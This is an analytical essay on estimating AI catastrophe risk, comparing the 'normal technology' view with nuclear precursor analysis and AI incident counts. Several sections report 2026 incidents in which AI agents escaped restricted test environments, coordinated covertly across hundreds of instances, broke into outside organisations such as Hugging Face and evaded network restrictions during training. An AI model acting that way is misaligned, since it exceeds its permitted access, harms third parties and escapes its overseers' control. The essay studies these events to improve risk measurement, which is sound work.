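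Running the same software on many machines can make them fail together, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, one fails on average, and the chance of ten or more failures is about 1 in 9 million. If they all share a software flaw that the same event would trigger everywhere, the average is still one, but all 1,000 fail in one year out of 1,000 and none fail in the other 999. A long record without failures is then much less reassuring, because no small failures would occur before the large one.

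### The case for ordinary safeguards

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) takes the opposing view, arguing that AI causes most of its benefits and harms when people use it, and that use spreads much more slowly than capability improves. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

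They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A company that sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had reported high accuracy in its own tests. In use, the tool missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis in testing but did not help catch sepsis early. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which keeps exposure low until the technology improves.

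Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute how likely escalation is, because organisations can limit what a system may access, monitor it, and shut it down automatically if it crosses a safety threshold. They expect an AI system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones, so a system that took instructions dangerously literally would fail early, when it could do little harm.

For failures per unit of use, the argument relies on companies' incentives, and on regulation where those incentives fall short. The steamboat industry, one of its examples, competed at the expense of safety until regulators intervened. Nuclear power is another. Governments had little reason to race each other to build unsafe reactors because accidents mostly harmed the country that had the reactor, and a public backlash slowed the industry. The argument excludes military AI.

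*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't show that AI belongs with past technologies. The objection is fair, because a slow start is evidence about exposure so far, and a technology can spread slowly for years before it can do something new. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers have long criticised alarm about nuclear power and the climate, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. That is a useful starting point, but the dispute is about whether AI is an exception.

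### What the 2026 incidents changed

The best evidence so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident affects each side's case differently.

The incident weakens the argument that slow adoption keeps exposure low. No customer was using these agents, so hospitals' caution about buying AI could not have prevented the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. Exposure to this kind of failure depends on how many hours agents run inside AI companies, which can grow without any change in the rest of the economy.

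It may be growing quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November report in which METR found that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders can't check how much of its research the agents now do.

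The incident also counts against the assumption that companies will take ordinary precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan write that known control methods would have prevented it, and that they had been too confident that companies would use them. In October they added, in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, that markets are bad at pricing rare, extreme losses. This makes companies' incentives a weaker safeguard against a catastrophe than against everyday accidents. None of this shows that the control methods fail, and a company can adopt a known method faster than researchers can invent one.

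The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with many closely linked parts. If his argument applies to AI, better precautions would reduce failures per hour of use but never eliminate them, and growing use could still raise the total.

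The agents' coordination is the strongest support for Steinhardt's argument. They were supposed to work separately, but The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. As a result, a failure that might have been limited to one agent involved hundreds. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

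Even so, the damage was limited. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, tightened the controls on its computing clusters and improved its alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan say the incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become obvious while AI is still far from able to do serious harm, and point out that the agents were poor at hiding their tracks. But they now think AI could soon make cyberattacks much more widespread, and regard cyberoffence as an urgent risk because agents can carry it out on their own.

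Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same events. He argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and that the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or try to take full control. A single incident can't establish how likely agents are to take those steps in the next failure, so we can't tell from it how much protection their absence provides.

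An early warning also does not guarantee that escalation becomes less likely. Three Mile Island led American operators to build better simulators and rewrite their emergency instructions, but Chernobyl happened seven years later in another country, with a different type of reactor. If AI incidents follow that pattern, the repairs at OpenAI and Hugging Face will reduce the danger at those two companies but do much less to prevent the next failure elsewhere.

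## AI incidents and what would count as evidence of a changed rate

In the summer of 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each serious fault at a reactor came to damaging the core. Analysts can use these estimates to detect whether reactors have become safer or more dangerous without waiting for a meltdown. A similar method would be very useful for AI, because no technology has yet caused a global catastrophe from which to estimate a rate.

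### Estimating meltdowns from near misses

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method.

1. Plants must by law report failures of safety systems and certain other events. The NRC's contractor reviews 100 to 200 of these reports a year and screens out about 85%.
2. For the rest, an analyst enters what happened into a model of the plant, which includes the chance that each remaining safeguard would also have failed.
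3. The model gives the probability that the event would have led to core damage. For a broken pump that nobody needed at the time, it gives the extra risk while the pump was out of order.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if its probability of leading to core damage is at least about one in a million, and a significant precursor if that probability is at least one in 1,000. In 1975, for example, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Operators cooled the core with other pumps. The NRC estimates that the fire had a 40% chance of leading to core damage.

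The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of accidents. For example, someone with a one-in-ten chance of missing the train each morning will miss it once in ten mornings on average. The totals below are from the NRC's list of significant precursors.

| Years | Significant precursors | Expected core-damage accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–79 | 41 | 1.0 |
| 1980–89 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 1990–99 | 3 | 0.01 |
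| 2000–23 | 1 | 0.006 |

The list leaves out Three Mile Island because its core was actually damaged. Without it, the method implies about one accident for 1969–79. One happened, but a single accident is a weak check on the method.

Precursors can reveal a change quickly. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the 169 precursors of 1969–79, including smaller ones, implied 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980–81 was 0.16. With 100 reactors, the earlier rate means an accident about every four years, and the later rate one about every 60. The later estimate needed only two years of data, and analysts selected events the same way for both periods. American power reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another core-damage accident. The earlier rate would have produced about ten in that time, and the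 later rate fewer than one.

Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. Sattison thinks it is inappropriate to infer overall trends from the programme's reports, because the selection rules and risk models changed so much. The NRC says its early screening typically ignored failures that left a backup working, which makes the early counts too low, but that the simpler calculations used until 1992 may have overstated some risks. The agency still concludes that safety appears to have improved significantly, but treats the precursor data as only one input.

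The number of precursors can also stay flat while the risk changes, because a few events account for most of the risk. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) found no trend in the number of precursors from 2015 to 2024 (p = 0.6). Two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

AI has no equivalent of the plant model. If one analyst thinks an AI agent's break-in has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escalating into a catastrophe, and another thinks 1 in 10 million, their estimates of the catastrophe rate differ by a factor of 10,000. Errors in these probabilities affect trends less. If all of an analyst's probabilities are ten times too high, so are the estimates for any two periods, and their ratio is still right. But the ratio will be wrong if more capable AI makes escalation more likely and the analyst doesn't allow for it.

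### What AI incident counts measure

The best-known count comes from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports submitted by the public. Editors group reports of the same event into one incident, and by October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents from 5,300 reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also relies on news reports. Its totals include hazards, which are events that could have led to harm but did not, so they aren't directly comparable with the database's.

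Stanford's AI Index, which uses the AI Incident Database, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls such figures severe underestimates and takes the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work. The totals are very probably too low, but that says nothing about the trend, which depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share recorded

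If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2023, and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, incidents per unit of use fell by about 19%.

The share of AI incidents that a database records can easily change. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters. Someone has to recognise that AI caused the harm, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, the database records 6% of all incidents. If 60% pass each filter, it records 13%, so the count roughly doubles without any additional incidents.

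Media attention affects several of these filters. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) adds that one product can generate many incidents, while slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone reports. New reporting requirements can also raise the count. The EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 require developers to report some serious incidents, so analysts should treat the start of each requirement as a possible break in reporting.

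Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare press coverage with a fuller record. Companies testing them in California must report every collision within ten days and state how many miles the cars drove. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which draws on press coverage. The monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12. A search for structural breaks found five in the official record and three in the database, and only two of the dates matched.

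The mileage data also provide one of the few AI incident rates per unit of exposure. Recorded incidents per million autonomous miles fell between December 2020 and November 2024, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.27). Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. That is plausible, but the database often had no incidents in a month, so the data are too sparse to establish a trend.

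Abraham and colleagues adjusted the count of deepfake incidents for media interest and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found a lasting rise that began in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But the popularity of software among programmers is a poor measure of how many deepfakes people make.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compared an index of incidents involving frontier AI with an index of its use, and found that use had grown substantially faster. This is evidence against a rise in ordinary incidents per unit of use, although both indices have biases. It is much weaker evidence about failures inside AI companies, which journalists usually can't see.

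### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

The largest known failure of this kind is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test would be scored.

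On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the cases went back to April and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run.

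In these cases, initiating failures happened at more than one company, with several models, in both testing and training. Neither company has published how many hours its agents ran, so outsiders can't calculate the rate of such failures. The dates are also a poor guide to the trend, because Anthropic's cases from April became public only after the Hugging Face disclosure, and a company that starts looking for old failures will find more of them.

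The cases leave the chance of escalation almost as uncertain as before. An NRC analyst would treat OpenAI's late detection of the July attack as a failed safeguard and look up how likely the other safeguards were to hold. For AI agents, nobody knows how much protection came from the agents' limited abilities, their narrow aim or the defences of the organisations they attacked. The 700 agents also shared information, so they are closer to one large failure than to 700 independent ones.

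The companies then changed their precautions. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September failure, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

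A pause reduces the number of incidents even if agents are no safer, because they run for fewer hours. An autumn with few incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the problem had been solved. The months after training resumes will be more informative, if the companies count failures per hour the same way as before.

### Evidence for and against a higher rate

The most direct evidence would be a rise in precursors per hour of agent use while reporting stayed constant. Suppose the old rate implies four break-ins in a year, given how much agents ran. An analyst would need to see at least nine to reject that rate at the 5% significance level. If the rate had tripled, the analyst would have an 84% chance of detecting the change from a single year of data. A threefold rise in the rate of global catastrophes would take about 150 years to detect with similar reliability.

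This speed depends on companies disclosing a constant share of break-ins. If they disclosed 80% instead of 40%, the same test would give a false alarm 41% of the time. If precursors per hour fell while use grew, that would be evidence against a higher rate, as long as companies were looking just as hard.

Controlled tests avoid the reporting problem because the testers know how many times they ran each model. The UK's AI Security Institute switched off the cybersecurity safeguards on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and tested it in a simulated network. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large increase per run, but the older model may sometimes have tried to attack such targets and failed. Comparing two models without their usual safeguards also can't establish a trend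 in real use.

A shift toward more severe incidents would be evidence that escalation is becoming more likely. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But the worst incident tends to be more severe when there are more incidents. If severity had the same distribution in 2023 and 2025, there would still be a 71% chance that the worst incident of the two years fell in 2025, because that year had more incidents. The share of incidents above a fixed level of harm would be more informative. If that share stayed flat or fell as the number of incidents grew, escalation would probably not be getting more likely.

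Repeated forecast failures could also show that the old rate no longer holds. If a forecaster publishes a median based on the old rate each year, and that rate is still right, the true number should exceed the median about half the time. The chance of it doing so five years in a row would be about 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they had expected companies to take better precautions, but one failed expectation is far from a pattern. It would be evidence against a break if forecasts based on the old rate remained accurate as agents became more capable and more widely used.

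Losing a safeguard can be evidence of a higher rate before the number of incidents changes, as when the chemical plant dismissed operators. Earlier machines needed operators and mostly failed one at a time, and AI agents that can coordinate without people weaken both limits. This is a reason to expect a higher rate, but we can't infer from it how much higher. New safeguards that held up when outside testers tried to defeat them would be evidence of a lower rate.

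None of these observations would measure the risk of every kind of AI catastrophe. If someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, for example, the harm could come without any agent leaving its restricted environment.

### Why to fix the thresholds in advance

Searching many measures for a change causes false alarms, just as searching many dates does. The NRC tested nine groups of precursors for trends over ten years and found only one significant trend, a decline at boiling-water reactors (p = 0.05). With that many tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

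People can also change their minds about which events matter after seeing them. Some took the July attack as a warning of a takeover, and others as reassurance that dangerous behaviour becomes visible early. To prevent this, both sides could agree now on what counts as a break-in, how to measure agent hours, who does the counting and how many cases would change their forecasts.

Thresholds sometimes need to change because early definitions leave out important events. The NRC, for example, now knows that a single failed safety system can matter even when its backup works. When analysts change a definition, they should also apply the new one to the old records. Otherwise, the change in definition may look like a change in the rate.

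### Whether any estimate is reliable enough for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who reject the forecast, so it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They say the forecasts are only guesses because there are no comparable past cases or reliable theory to base them on.

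Narayanan and Kapoor point to the spread of answers in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. That bias may be real, but nobody can measure its size without knowing the true risk.

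They allow an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one hits. Precursor analysis is a similar attempt to extrapolate from small accidents to large ones. It works fairly well for reactors because engineers know how the parts of a plant fail, but no comparable model connects an AI agent's break-in to the end of humanity.

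The objection is strong against a costly policy that depends on one number, such as a permanent ban justified by a 10% chance of extinction, but much weaker against a requirement to report break-ins and agent hours. The break-ins that have already happened are enough to justify that requirement, whatever the probability of extinction. American nuclear plants likewise had to report their failures before the NRC began turning those reports into probabilities.

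### When "AI is different" can't be tested

A believer in AI risk can defend the claim that AI is different against any evidence. If a sceptic cites the record of earlier technologies, the believer can reply that those technologies weren't intelligent. If the sceptic cites today's AI, the believer can reply that the danger comes from future systems, and if the sceptic names a practical obstacle, that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it. Each reply could be true, but someone who has an answer to any contrary evidence can't claim that the evidence supports them.

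Sceptics can likewise protect their view by attributing every incident to ordinary carelessness and treating every quiet year as confirmation that AI is a normal technology.

Either side can make its claim testable by naming a difference and predicting what follows from it. For example, someone who thinks coordination makes AI dangerous could predict that break-ins involving many agents will become more common per agent hour as models improve. If they become rarer while reporting stays constant, that person should lower their estimate. Someone who expects danger only from much more capable systems should also say what signs to expect first.

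In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against the opposite mistake of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process could also reduce exaggerated fears, because implausible steps are easier to see in a detailed story. The underwriters would still have very little data on AI, so their probabilities would be open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

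### What replaces an abandoned base rate

A forecaster who rejects the record of past technologies still needs a starting estimate. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* compares several reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a much more capable species | 0–67% | 6.7% |
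| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The figure for earlier inventions is above zero, even though none has caused human extinction, because it comes from a prior that gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction. The result depends heavily on how the forecaster counts inventions. Counting eighty separately gives 0.6%, while grouping them into seven broad categories gives 6%.

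Estimates depend on the outcome being predicted as well as the reference class. Freitas-Groff's estimates for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control range from 5% to 60%, far above his estimates for extinction. He expects the risk of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control, to fall between the two.

Freitas-Groff offers these figures as starting points and encourages forecasters to adjust them. He accepts that opponents can choose different classes, but thinks the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Evidence from precursors can shift weight from one class to another. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% weight to the comparison with a more capable species and 90% to the comparison with other extinction risks, for a starting estimate of 0.7%. If new evidence about agents is three times as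 probable under the first comparison, the weight on that comparison rises to 25% and the estimate rises to 1.7%. If the forecaster had started with equal weights, the same evidence would raise the estimate from 3.3% to 5%.
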